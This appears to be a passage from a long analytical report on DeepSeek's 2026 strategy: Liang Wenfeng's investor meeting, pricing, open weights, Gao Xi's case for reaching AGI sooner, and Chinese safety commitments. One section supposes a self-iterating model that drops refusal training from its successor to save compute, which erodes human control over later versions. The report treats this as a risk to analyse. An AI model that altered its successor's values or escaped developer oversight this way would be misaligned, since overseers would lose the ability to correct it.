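where *c* is a constant and *p* measures how strongly better AI speeds up research. If *p* is 0, AI gives no help and progress follows a straight line. If *p* is 1, the level doubles at regular intervals. Between 0 and 1 the curve still bends upwards, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Above 1 each doubling takes less time, and the curve would reach infinity on a definite date, which is close to what the prophets had in mind. Liang's description fits any value above 0 and up to 1. He gave no estimate, and nobody knows the true figure.

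Gradual progress can be fast. If the level doubled every six months, it would be 16 times as high after two years, without a sudden jump.

Shortages of computing power would slow the process, and Liang described a severe one. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. He said the largest American models used around 800 billion weights at a time, against tens of billions in China, and that training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's newest. He saw no limit yet to what larger models could do, but there was a limit to what DeepSeek could afford. His numbers are rough, since in a single answer he put China's lag at 6 to 12 months, 12 to 18 months and two years.

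Using AI to do research would not remove DeepSeek's shortage of chips. Suppose a new model takes 12 months, with six spent on thinking and programming and six on waiting for chips to finish experiments and training. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the total falls to 6.6 months, which is less than twice as fast. Self-iteration could therefore help DeepSeek less than it helps a company with 20 times the chips. Liang's best answer is that the hardest problem, continual learning, needs ideas more than computing power.

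### Risk in the Chinese text

ChinaTalk found that "the dangers of potential AGI never come up" in the conversation. The Chinese text on Gelonghui supports this, as it does not contain the words for safety (安全), alignment (对齐), loss of control (失控) or danger (危险). The word for risk (风险) occurs four times, always about business. Liang first mentions risk as one reason it is fair to set prices that recover the cost of the servers in ten months. The other three uses are in a passage about staff. He says there is basically no risk that DeepSeek will fail to build AGI if the team stays together. He calls people leaving the greatest risk, and says the funding round has reduced it by giving employees valuable share options.

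Liang didn't discuss danger in other terms either, though two passages come near it. He said that better training could reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence, but that DeepSeek treated them as a product problem and not a priority. He also said that a model able to spend two months learning a job could replace people. He meant this as a measure of progress and did not discuss what would happen to those people. Six months earlier, Chen had represented DeepSeek at Wuzhen and warned about AI replacing workers.

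This silence is more significant than the silence in the Waves interviews. A journalist chose the subjects of those interviews, whereas at the meeting Liang talked for about two and a half hours before the open discussion, partly in reply to written questions. He described AI that would build better AI, a subject that leads many researchers to the question of control. Fear of alarming headlines is a poor explanation for the silence, because he wasn't addressing the public and the host had asked everyone not to record the screen or pass on sensitive figures.

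The audience is a better explanation for Liang's silence on AI risk. Investors were deciding what to do with billions of yuan, and they asked about chips, staff, revenue and a stock market listing. Even a founder who worried about AI risk might have thought this was the wrong meeting to raise it. But investors also have a financial interest in safety, since a government could block a company's releases after one serious case of misuse. If Liang had expected safety to slow the roadmap or take up much of the budget, he would have had good reason to warn them.

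Safety probably played little part in the plan Liang was asking investors to fund. Editing could have removed a sentence about risk from the transcript, but it is unlikely to have removed the whole topic without leaving a gap in the conversation. Liang's private opinion of the danger is much harder to infer. Whatever he said in the meeting, DeepSeek was doing some safety work. It had trained R1 to be harmless, and it posted its risk policy in December.

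### Self-iteration and the alignment target

What a model is aligned to matters more at self-iteration than at any of the other four steps. At every earlier step, people decide what the next model should value. They choose the examples, write the guidelines and read the test results, so they can correct one version's mistakes in the next. A model that develops its own successor takes over some of these decisions, so a mistake in its values can affect the process meant to correct it.

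DeepSeek has already used a model in this way on a small scale, when it relied on V3's judgements to decide which answers counted as helpful in training R1. A self-iterating model would do far more. Suppose DeepSeek tells it to make a successor that is better at AI research. Thousands of the training examples teach refusals, including the refusal to help a father imprison his adult daughter. These examples don't improve the research score, so the model leaves them out to save computing time. It has no bad intentions and has followed its instructions, which didn't include the values that the successor needed to keep.

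Such mistakes can add up. If each new version had a 2% chance of a serious fault in its values that nobody noticed, the chance of at least one in 20 versions would be

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The 2% figure is invented, and good testing would lower it. But faster development leaves people less time to test each version, and the models become harder to judge as they surpass the people judging them.

"Useful to us" describes a task the model should do well, but it still doesn't specify whom the model should refuse to harm while doing it, or whether it should stop when its developers want to change course. If DeepSeek published the weights of such a model, as Liang expected to do even with its strongest ones, other people with enough chips could also use it to build successors for their own purposes.

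Self-iteration seems to deserve more concern than agents or robots because it could end people's control over the next version. As long as people have that control, they can fix what went wrong in the last version. In Liang's plan, models that had already been through self-iteration would also design the robots. Agents and robots could still do great harm, since companies are already using agents and robots can injure people directly.

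Liang's belief that the change will be gradual is the most reassuring part of his account. If he is right, there will be many intermediate versions, and developers could hand over a little of the work and check the results before handing over more. That would require DeepSeek to decide beforehand which values each version must keep and to wait when a test fails, but the roadmap he gave investors had no step for either.

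## Liang Wenfeng's May 2026 investor meeting: open source, profit and who should benefit

According to the unconfirmed transcript, Liang also told the investors why DeepSeek wanted to reach AGI and how much money it meant to make on the way. He said that the company began out of goodwill towards the world and was more likely to succeed if it limited its own share of the profits. He also said it would probably keep publishing even its strongest models. He called this policy "restraint" (克制). Nobody can check his motives, but DeepSeek's prices, licences and fundraising are on record.

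### A vision that nobody wrote down

Liang said the first few dozen employees had started with "very great goodwill towards this world" (对这个世界非常大的善意) and had joined to make something useful to humanity, not to get rich. He admitted that other temptations appeared once it became clear how much money was at stake, but said the original vision remained.

Liang took the idea of running a company by its vision from Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, whom he had admired as a manager 20 years earlier. He said a company's vision was how it behaved, not a slogan on the wall. Nobody had written down DeepSeek's vision, and he accepted that each employee might understand it a little differently.

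DeepSeek (2026) states the goal in writing on its website, where it describes itself as a research company "focused on building world-leading general artificial intelligence". The goodwill, which concerns why DeepSeek wants AGI and for whom, is not in writing, and the transcript is the only source for it. In *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, Jiang (2026) quotes a source who recalled Liang saying that DeepSeek wanted to do anything that would make models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else.

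Outsiders can't easily hold a company to a vision that it hasn't written down. If DeepSeek tripled its prices for hospitals, a critic could call this a betrayal of its goodwill, and Liang could reply that the money would pay for research that helped more patients. But if DeepSeek had promised in writing never to charge hospitals more than cost, anyone could see that it had broken its word. A company can abandon a written promise too, but outsiders can see what it has given up. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money in 2019 and dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

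DeepSeek's employees are the people most likely to enforce the vision. Liang said he made decisions by consensus and that keeping the team together was the company's one core interest, so employees who thought DeepSeek had lost its purpose could hurt it by leaving. But they now also have a financial interest in DeepSeek earning more from its users. Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) reported that the first funding round came with a new pool of employee share options equal to 5% of the company, worth about 17.5 billion yuan at the round's price.

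The planned stock market listing would require more written disclosure, because a prospectus must describe a company's business and plans, and regulators can punish false statements in it.

### The argument for restraint

Liang said open source and profit had always conflicted in ordinary software because a company's whole market might be worth only a few billion dollars a year. But AI might eventually account for a tenth of global GDP, and he argued that no company could keep that much for itself because others would find ways to stop it. He concluded that a company needed a mechanism to limit its own gains, and that the more it limited them, the more likely it was to succeed.

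He later described this as a contest in which a company that wants 5% of world GDP will lose to one that is content with 1%, which will lose to one that asks for 0.1%. The contest ends when a company takes too little to survive.

With this kind of restraint, DeepSeek would still be enormous. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so 0.1% of it is $120 billion. DeepSeek's revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by October, according to 孔 (2026), in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*. Liang told the investors that even a small share would be plenty. He was postponing profit more than giving it up. When millions of people suddenly began using DeepSeek's app in early 2025, the company made no effort to profit from them, and he compared such opportunities to sesame seeds not worth chasing when there was a watermelon further on.

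Liang made a moral claim and a strategic claim, mostly without separating them. The moral claim is that AI should be useful to people and cheap enough for everyone, even if the company could earn more. The strategic claim is that taking less profit raises the odds of reaching AGI. Both have so far been reasons for low prices and open weights, so DeepSeek's behaviour doesn't show which matters more to Liang. If DeepSeek had a model that nobody could match for two years, the moral reason to keep it cheap would remain, but most of the strategic reason would disappear because no rival could offer the same thing for less.

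The strategic claim is weakest where companies sell different products. In August 2026 Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for its Fable 5 model, more than 12 times the new peak price of DeepSeek's V4-Pro (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). Two months later, 孔 reported that Anthropic was expected to list its shares at a value of $1.5–2 trillion. Many customers will evidently pay much more for a better model. Liang's argument will get stronger if, as he expected, the leading models end up differing mainly in cost, timing and user experience.

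As evidence, he cited DeepSeek's own success. He said the company had started with little money, few chips and no fame, and that he couldn't explain its achievements without restraint. But High-Flyer's money and unusually large stock of chips explain at least as much of that success as restraint does.

DeepSeek could also have bought more computing power with the profit it gave up. Liang called its lack of computing power its main disadvantage against American companies, but he had a fairly good answer. Chips were so scarce that he thought his purchasing staff would be doing outstandingly well to spend even 20 billion yuan within the year. Lower prices also pleased the researchers he most needed to keep.

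### What "ten months" means

DeepSeek earns most of its money from its API, which lets developers send requests to its models and pay by the token. Liang said the company set its API prices to recover the cost of a server in ten months, which he called a reasonable profit.

Suppose a server costs 3 million yuan. To recover that in ten months, it has to bring in 300,000 yuan a month. An accountant would spread the cost over the machine's useful life, which gives about 83,000 yuan a month over three years or 50,000 over five. If prices and use stayed the same, the server would earn

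300,000 × 60 = 18 million yuan

in five years, or six times its cost. Over three years it would earn 3.6 times its cost. This explains why Liang said that ten months meant a "six-fold profit", though six is really the ratio of revenue to cost, and the profit would be five times the cost before electricity and other expenses. He would write off Nvidia chips over five years and Huawei's over three at most, so the same rule produces much less profit on Huawei hardware.

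ChinaTalk noted that DeepSeek had published a similar ratio in February 2025, when it reported a profit margin of 545% for R1, which means revenue of about 6.5 times cost. DeepSeek said then that its real income was much lower, partly because its website and app were free to use. During the investor meeting, someone typed that ten months was too profitable, and Liang agreed there was room to cut prices.

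These are large margins on servers, but they leave out salaries, research and the cost of training new models. Huxiu reported that DeepSeek had revenue of 475 million yuan and a net loss of 715 million yuan from January to July 2026.

Liang said that DeepSeek could earn more by raising prices, because demand hardly responded to price at this level. He said that doubling prices would nearly double revenue. If customers cut their use by 5%, for example, revenue would rise by 90%. On his estimate, DeepSeek was giving up almost as much revenue as it collected. He gave the same reason for not cutting prices further, saying that everyone could already afford the service and a lower price would add little to people's happiness. He offered no data for either claim.

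### A price cut and a price rise

Liang said his staff cared a lot about prices. DeepSeek had priced one model high because it feared too much demand, and the team was unhappy. When he cut the price to a quarter of the original, many people cheered in the company's group chat.

The model was probably V4-Pro, although Huxiu's version of the transcript calls it "DDCP", which is not the name of any DeepSeek model. Quartz (2026) reported a temporary 75% discount on V4-Pro in late April, which fits the story. Zhang reported in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* that DeepSeek made the discount permanent on 22 May, two days after the date given for the meeting. The "V3.2 Flash" that Liang gives as an example of the ten-month rule is probably V4-Flash. The "Office" and "MILOS" that an investor mentions are probably Anthropic's Opus and Mythos.

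By September, the price had changed from a quarter of the launch price. Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model* gives the launch and discounted prices, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) gives the September prices.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Price per million output tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, at launch | V4-Pro | $3.48 | Engadget |
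| Late April to mid-August | V4-Pro | $0.87 | Engadget |
| Mid-August | V4-Pro | $3.96 peak, $1.98 off-peak | Rai |
| 10 September | V4.1-Flash | $1.20 peak, $0.60 off-peak | Franzen |

In August the peak price rose to 14% above the launch price. Some users faced a larger increase. Yicai's *DeepSeek不再白菜价？API最高涨11倍* (2026) reported that DeepSeek would charge 12 times as much at peak hours for input it had already processed and stored, which makes up much of what AI agents read.

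DeepSeek said it was changing prices to allocate its resources more reasonably. That is hard to reconcile with Liang's view that higher prices barely reduce use, because they would then do little to relieve a shortage. Customers could still move work out of the busy hours to get half-price evenings, but DeepSeek could have offered an evening discount without raising the daytime price more than fourfold.

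In September DeepSeek moved V4-Pro's customers to V4.1-Flash, which it said was better and cheaper to run, and charged them the lower Flash rates until a new Pro model was ready. They now pay less for output than in May during off-peak hours, and more during peak hours. Customers of the old V4-Flash paid $0.28 before August, and the new rates are two to four times that.

DeepSeek may also now be recovering its costs faster than Liang's rule requires. 孔 reported that a chip running V4.1-Flash brought in $38 an hour at off-peak rates, or $912 a day. Even if the chip and its share of the server cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in under four months. Chips aren't always busy and have running costs, so the true period is longer. In the same article, 孔 reported that annualised revenue had doubled in about three months. That fits Liang's claim that customers would accept higher prices, though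 a new model and growing demand for agents could also explain the increase.

Liang said low prices were good for the company, society and everyone. He wanted other businesses to profit from building on DeepSeek's models, and said he would help even competitors such as Alibaba and Moonshot reproduce its work. These businesses all benefit by using or selling AI, but cheaper models also give employers more reason to replace workers such as bookkeepers, who do not share in those gains if they lose their jobs.

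### Why DeepSeek took outside money

In 2024 Liang had no short-term plans to raise money, but in June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from Liang himself. October's round brought the total to about 156.5 billion yuan, according to TMTPost.

Huxiu attributed the change mainly to departures. Ten of the V4 report's nearly 300 authors had left, and Tencent and ByteDance had hired two of DeepSeek's leading researchers. DeepSeek's employees held share options, but without outside investors these had no market price and could not compete with cash. The company was also building its own data centres. Huxiu's *500亿，梁文锋“不学”任正非了* (2026) put High-Flyer's rumoured profit at about 5 billion yuan a year, so the first round raised roughly ten years of the hedge fund's profit.

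Liang kept control of DeepSeek after taking outside money. Most outside investors had no votes and agreed to keep their shares for five years. Some asked for better terms in the second round but found almost no room to negotiate, according to the STAR Market Daily's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026). Investors received little information about the company. Liang had said in May that he chose backers whose interests were closest to DeepSeek's.

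These terms protect the research from shareholders who want quick profits, which supports Liang's claim to put AGI first. They also prevent shareholders from holding him to his promise of restraint. That restraint limits what DeepSeek takes from its customers but has not limited Liang's own fortune. 郭 reported that a list published in October ranked him the seventh-richest person in China, with 280 billion yuan.

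### Why open weights need not cost DeepSeek customers

In 2024 Liang had defended openness mainly as a way to attract good researchers and build an ecosystem. At the 2026 meeting he added that other companies could not run DeepSeek's models as cheaply as DeepSeek, although its permissive licence lets any cloud company run them and keep the revenue. He thought costs at Alibaba or Tencent would be several times DeepSeek's, so they would make no profit at DeepSeek's prices.

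A rival with costs "several times" DeepSeek's might still make a profit. If DeepSeek's revenue is six times the cost of its hardware, a rival with three times the costs would still take in twice what it spent on hardware. Its profit would disappear only if its costs were close to six times DeepSeek's, or if it had large expenses besides hardware.

Liang acknowledged that the argument depended on restraint. If DeepSeek wanted a hundred-fold profit, he said, a company with 20 times the costs could run the same model and charge less. Open weights are therefore the kind of mechanism he said a company needed to limit its own gains. They work this way for any model DeepSeek has already published, because it can't take the weights back, but it can still choose not to publish the next one.

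Liang also said he wasn't worried that others would run DeepSeek's models, only that they would run them badly. DeepSeek's later conduct supports this. On 20 October it published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models efficiently, as 孔 reported. The release helps competitors close the cost gap that Liang's commercial argument depends on, though DeepSeek probably keeps some advantage from its scale and experience.

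### How firm the promise is

DeepSeek's record on openness is strong. ChinaTalk found that DeepSeek had released all its models since R1 under the MIT licence. DeepSeek used the same licence for V4.1-Flash in September and for the update it posted on Hugging Face in October. Liang told investors that DeepSeek did not publish a weaker model and keep a better one for its own service. Outsiders can test that claim by comparing the published model with the one DeepSeek runs on its service.

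He was less definite about future models. He said he thought DeepSeek would stay open source and that its strongest models would "probably" (可能) be open too, because he saw no clear benefit in closing them. The Chinese word can mean anything from "possibly" to "probably", so Reuters was fair to write that DeepSeek was "likely" to keep them open. The summary at the top of Huxiu's transcript omits the qualification and presents it as certain that the strongest models will stay open. This commitment is weaker than his flat statement in 2024 that DeepSeek would not go closed-source, and his reason for it would no longer hold if he came to see a benefit in keeping a model private.

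Transcription errors leave even this wording uncertain. In Huxiu's text, Liang describes "not open-sourcing" (不开源) as a concession to others, but he must have meant the opposite. Elsewhere he says that DeepSeek "won't pressure people" (不会逼人), which makes little sense in a passage about open source. This may be a software transcription error for "won't go closed-source" (不会闭源), in which case he was firmer than he appears in the surviving text.

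The decision to release DeepSeek's models openly is also not entirely Liang's. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get its approval before sharing frontier AI models abroad, according to Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*. Under the draft, the ministry would approve open-source technology automatically, so the rule as it stands would not stop DeepSeek's releases. But if the rule took effect and the ministry later withdrew the automatic approval, DeepSeek could need permission to publish its strongest models.

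## Gao Xi at Wuzhen in November 2026: sharing methods so that AGI comes sooner

On 3 November 2026, the DeepSeek research engineer Gao Xi told the World Internet Conference that the company publishes its work so that AGI will arrive sooner. He said that the real opponent in AI was time, that everyone would gain from AGI whichever company built it, and that developers should publish new methods as soon as they find them. He also acknowledged that open source may make AI's safety problems larger, which Liang had not said in either of his interviews or, according to the transcript, to his investors.

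### What Gao said

Gao spoke in an almost hour-long dialogue moderated by Wang Jian, who had also chaired Chen's panel the year before. The other speakers were Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models; Feng Wen, chief architect of the developer MiniMax; and John Higgins, who chairs an international association for AI governance. 新华网's *从这场乌镇对话，读懂构建AI开源生态关键词* (2026) noted that "open source" was at the centre of the conference's theme for the first time.

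Wang first asked Gao why DeepSeek gave away its best models. Gao answered that if AGI was ten years away he would like it in one, and if it was one year away he would like it tomorrow, according to 朱's *三问AI开放共生* (2026). He recalled that when he first used ChatGPT in early 2023, scientific breakthroughs with AI that he had only imagined suddenly seemed within reach. Since then, he said, models had gone from translation and chat to competition problems and then to problems mathematicians had not solved.

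Gao does not define AGI in any of the press accounts. He used the term for a technology that would make discoveries, such as a treatment for cancer. This differs from both Liang's use of it for human-like intelligence and Chen's for the replacement of most jobs.

Gao argued that a company that blocks its rivals also blocks the arrival of AGI. In his view, DeepSeek should quickly adopt solutions that others find and share the ones it finds itself. Both 朱 and 张 report that he described open source as a selfless act done for selfish reasons, because the company that publishes also benefits from the better models others build.

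His advice to publish at once applied to methods, such as cheaper training or a better model structure, and was not a promise to release every model's weights immediately. A paper on cheaper training is of little use to a criminal without a large computing cluster, but finished weights could be useful straight away.

Yicai Global connected the remarks to DeepInfer, the software DeepSeek had published two weeks earlier, and wrote that the company published it to help AGI arrive sooner. In the Chinese original, 第一财经's *让AGI更快到来！DeepSeek工程师乌镇谈开源* (2026), Gao explains DeepSeek's openness in general, and the reporter then mentions the release. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026), DeepSeek's own announcement gave the more ordinary aim of lowering the cost and power consumption of AI services,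 and promised to publish the corresponding code for future models too. DeepSeek was already using DeepInfer to serve V4.1-Flash when it published the software, so it does not always share its work strictly "at once".

### The argument for reaching AGI sooner

Gao's case depends on four claims:

- Publishing methods brings AGI forward.
- The benefits of AGI will spread, whoever builds it.
- Delay costs lives and welfare.
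- Reaching AGI earlier is not more dangerous, or not by enough to outweigh the gains.

Gao made all of these claims except the one about danger, which does not appear in any account of the session. But his argument depends on it, because someone who thought haste made a catastrophe much more likely could accept everything else he said and still want to wait.

The claim that publishing saves time is plausible. Suppose three companies would each spend four months finding the same way to cut training costs. If one finds it early and publishes, the other two can spend their four months on something else. But companies may invest less in research if they can't keep a lead, and those that publish nothing can still use DeepSeek's methods. American companies with far more chips than DeepSeek may gain the most. That wouldn't trouble Gao if he really doesn't mind who reaches AGI first. He gave no estimate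 of how much time openness saves.

### Whether the benefits spread

Gao said that when AGI arrives, nobody will care which company it came from. The best example for him is medicine, since a cancer patient wants a drug that works and has little reason to care who discovered it. Knowledge also tends to leak, patents expire, and competition lowers prices. Liu said in the same session that open models already keep the owners of closed models from charging monopoly prices.

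But benefits can take a long time to spread. Effective combinations of HIV drugs reached patients in rich countries in 1996, and ten years later most Africans who needed them still did not have them, because of price and politics. AGI could also give its owner military or political power, which doesn't spread to everyone as a cure eventually does. And people who lose their jobs to AI, as Chen had warned many would, may be worse off despite the new medicine.

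Gao's claim is also hard to reconcile with Liang's hope in 2023 that the technology would not be monopolised by some people and companies. If monopoly is a danger, it matters who builds AGI and on what terms they let others use it. The two views are consistent only if Gao meant that nobody will care who built AGI provided that everyone can use it. On that reading, Gao can't assume that the benefits will spread whoever builds AGI, because their spread depends on openness.

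### What a year's delay costs

*全球开源领军者的“中国之约”* (陈雷, 2026) has the most detailed version of Gao's example. In it, AGI might bring a cure for some kind of cancer, so if AGI came a year late, people who could have been saved would die in that year. This is a strong point, and people who want to slow AGI development sometimes pass over it too quickly. Delaying any technology that would save lives means that some people die waiting for it.

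Delaying AGI by a year would also delay cures, even though new drugs need years of trials. If trials take six years, a cure designed in 2030 reaches patients in 2036, and one designed in 2031 reaches them in 2037. The delay would matter less if hospitals could only run a limited number of trials. AGI might then add thousands of promising drugs to the many already waiting for trials, and getting them a year earlier would save fewer people.

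If biologists could find the cure without AGI, using today's models or a specialised system for designing proteins, slowing work on the most capable general models would do these patients little harm.

### Whether sooner is more dangerous

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing claim about danger. About 60 million people die each year, in a world of about 8.2 billion. Suppose, very generously, that AGI would prevent all of these deaths. Getting it a year earlier would then save

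60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7%

of the world's population. If lives are all that counts, hurrying by a year is worth it only if it raises the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by less than 0.7 percentage points. If AGI prevented one death in ten, the limit would be 0.07 points. Getting AGI in one year instead of ten, as Gao wished, would raise either limit ninefold.

Counting future generations would make the limit much stricter, because a disaster that killed everyone would also prevent them from being born. Counting the poverty AGI might end, or the pandemics and wars it might prevent, would loosen the limit. Nobody knows how much risk a year of preparation removes. Someone who thinks it removes two percentage points should want to wait the year, while someone who thinks it removes almost none should agree with Gao.

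Waiting could itself be dangerous. If researchers stopped for five years while factories kept making chips, the first company to start again could train a much larger model in one go. People would have fewer intermediate versions to learn from, and they would lose the gradual change that Liang expected. This is a good argument against a long pause that leaves chip production alone, but a weaker one against a slower, steady pace, which would keep the intermediate versions and give people longer with each one.

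Gao's two wishes also differ in how much they would reduce safety. Cutting the wait from ten years to one removes a lot of time, but for much of that time nobody would have had a system close to AGI to study. The second wish, cutting the last year to a day, removes the period when researchers could test something very like AGI, so a person could reasonably share the first wish and reject the second.

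### Gao on the risks of open models

Wang's second question was about safety. Gao said that open and closed models both carry risks, from malicious people or from the models themselves, that are hard to avoid completely. He conceded that open source might increase these risks, according to 刘吉东 and 丁瑜 (2026), in *人工智能乌镇对话*. They report that DeepSeek is exploring two responses, analysing its models and limiting some of their capabilities, and that the research is unfinished.

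The accounts differ slightly on whose work this is. 陈雷 also attributes it to Gao's team and adds that the team will keep sharing its results. 贾 (2026) reports in *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* that Gao said many developers are doing such things. Both could be true, and since two of the three accounts attribute the work to Gao's team, there is fairly good evidence that he was talking about DeepSeek.

Limits on a model's capabilities stay in the weights that people download, unlike a filter on DeepSeek's own service. A developer might, for example, leave detailed material on dangerous viruses out of the training data. Someone with that material and enough computing power could still train the model on it, but this is harder than removing a filter.

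Gao's wish to have AGI tomorrow is in tension with this, because AGI would then arrive before DeepSeek had finished the research meant to make open models safer. He may have been speaking loosely to show how much he wanted it. He also said the safety research would be an important milestone in the development of AGI once it matured, so he may think of it as part of the same work. In that case, publishing it quickly would help too. A cheaper training method also makes safety experiments cheaper, though a company can just as easily spend the savings on a more capable model.

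### Liu Dayiheng's answer

Liu favours open source as much as Gao does. Alibaba had released more than 460 Qwen models, and people had downloaded them over 4 billion times. But Liu was more specific about the dangers. He said a developer can't withdraw or repair an open model as it can a closed one, and that an open model has no outside barrier to protect it. Its safety depends largely on what it learned in the later stages of training, and others can find ways around that.

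Liu opposed a common proposal for dealing with this, which is to grade models by capability and restrict access to the strongest. He argued that developers may underestimate what a model can do, because better training methods could bring out hidden abilities years after its release. He wanted governments and the industry to look beyond the model, to laws, industry standards and more infrastructure.

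The point about hidden abilities is right, but it supports caution at least as well as it supports Liu's conclusion. Suppose testers find that a model can't help an amateur hacker break into a hospital's computers, and two years later someone trains a downloaded copy until it can. The test result was falsely reassuring, as Liu feared. Dropping the test would not have protected the hospital, but a wider margin of safety before release might have.

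Liu's remedies could still do a lot of good, but they need some of the time that Gao hoped to save. Hospitals can repair their software, and Liu expected open models to help defenders find its weaknesses. Police can prosecute people who misuse a model, wherever it came from. Cheaper training does not make legislatures pass laws faster, though, and hospitals can take years to replace old computers.

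Of the speakers, Higgins most clearly accepted some delay. He said a friend who chaired a bank was anxious about using open-source AI because he did not know where the models came from. Higgins wanted common tests and standards, and admitted that developers might feel slowed down and even frustrated by them.

### The American calls to slow down

Several American AI leaders had called for slower AI development seven weeks before Gao spoke. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged companies on 12 September to slow their work on more powerful models. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* links the timing to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic a few days earlier and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman, of OpenAI, and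 Musk soon backed the call. Isaac (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too.

Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, described this as a call to slow the "rollout" of AI tools. But the passage Isaac quotes from Amodei's essay is about companies improving their models' capabilities more slowly, "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Hospitals and laboratories could keep adopting existing models during such a slowdown, so fewer of Gao's patients would die than if the use of AI stopped. It would still delay any cure that needed a more capable model.

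In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had made a more cautious request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. They wanted the "option to buy time" rather than an immediate slowdown, and pointed out that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

Amodei and Gao both expect AI to bring great benefits, and they disagree mainly about whether the risks justify a slower pace. Their companies' interests also differ. A company in the lead might welcome rules that keep its rivals behind, while DeepSeek, which Liang told investors was behind the best American developers, has more to gain from shared methods and continued speed. These interests are a reason to check both arguments carefully, but they don't refute either one.

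Chen said in 2025 that slowing down was unrealistic because everyone was trying to profit from AI. Gao's position is stronger, since his argument implies that a slowdown would be a mistake even if every company agreed to it. In the press accounts of the session, neither he nor anyone else on stage mentions the American calls, so his remarks are not evidence of how DeepSeek would respond to a proposed agreement.

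DeepSeek could affect such an agreement without responding to it. If the leading American companies slowed down while DeepSeek went on publishing better methods, developers outside the agreement could use those methods to catch up, and the companies inside it would find it harder to keep to it. Publication would also help the people enforcing the agreement, who could read DeepSeek's papers and test its models to see how far it had got.

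## What DeepSeek has published and promised on AI risk

DeepSeek has written more about AI risk than Liang is known to have said. It signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 and published a safety evaluation of R1 in September 2025. In November 2026 an outside organisation published tests of V4-Pro that DeepSeek had paid for. The tests found weak protection against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). A week later DeepSeek posted its risk policy, but the file was gone the next day.

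### The safety commitments of December 2024

The commitments came from China's AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the country's industry ministry. DeepSeek was one of the first 17 companies to sign, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). The name "DeepSeek" does not appear in an unofficial English text of the alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), but the list of signatories includes "Beijing DeepQuest AI", and "deep quest" is a fairly literal translation of DeepSeek's Chinese name, 深度求索.

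Signatories made six promises:

- Put someone in charge of safety and set up a team to assess risks.
- Test models before releasing or updating them.
- Protect training data and users' data.
- Secure the computers and software that run the models.
- Tell the public what the models can do, where they fall short and what risks they carry.
- Research the safety of new kinds of AI and share the findings.

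DeepSeek has at least taken a step towards the first, since Wu Shaoqing appeared in public as its head of AI governance in 2025.

The first promise also includes adopting "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", which matters more to DeepSeek than to most of the other signatories. The signatories did not define "appropriate", so a company could claim to have kept the promise whether it added a warning to its licence or spent three months testing the weights before release.

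Singer compared the text with the commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul signatories agreed to set red lines and plan what to do if a model crossed them. For example, a developer might decide not to release a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The Chinese signatories promised only to set "realistic safety risk baselines" of their own. Singer suggested that red lines might have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted AI to help the economy.

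The promise on testing prioritizes a model's performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Such tests could catch a medical chatbot that recommends the wrong dose, but they could easily miss a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers.

The sixth promise is the most relevant to Liang's plans. Signatories promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, both of which are steps on the staircase that Liang described to investors in May 2026. He reportedly didn't mention that either could be dangerous, although DeepSeek had made this promise 17 months earlier.

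### Whether anyone checks

The signatories accepted "the oversight of all stakeholders" but named no auditor and set no penalty. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, drafted the text. According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), 22 companies had signed by January 2026, and 18 had disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the promises. They described 43 practices, including how they organised safety teams and did red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as a malicious user would. CAICT did not name the 18, so its report doesn't show whether DeepSeek was among them.

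CAICT described tests to confirm these disclosures as something the industry could do in the future. At the time, companies were reporting on themselves, and a firm that claimed to red-team every model might have spent anywhere from an afternoon to two months on it.

The commitments may still influence companies, because those that expect them to become law have some reason to prepare. Singer noted that pledges the alliance organised in 2019 and 2020 came before binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

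A revised version followed in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from this second round, but there is little evidence that DeepSeek refused to sign. The text of CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) lists no companies, and the members of CnAISDA, a network of Chinese research institutions, issued it in their own name.

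The revision was stronger on misuse, because it added a promise to assess and prevent the abuse of AI in high-risk situations. But it was weaker on control, because it dropped the sixth promise's phrase about uncontrollable elements in agents and robots and added nothing equivalent.

### Safety in the R1 and V4 papers

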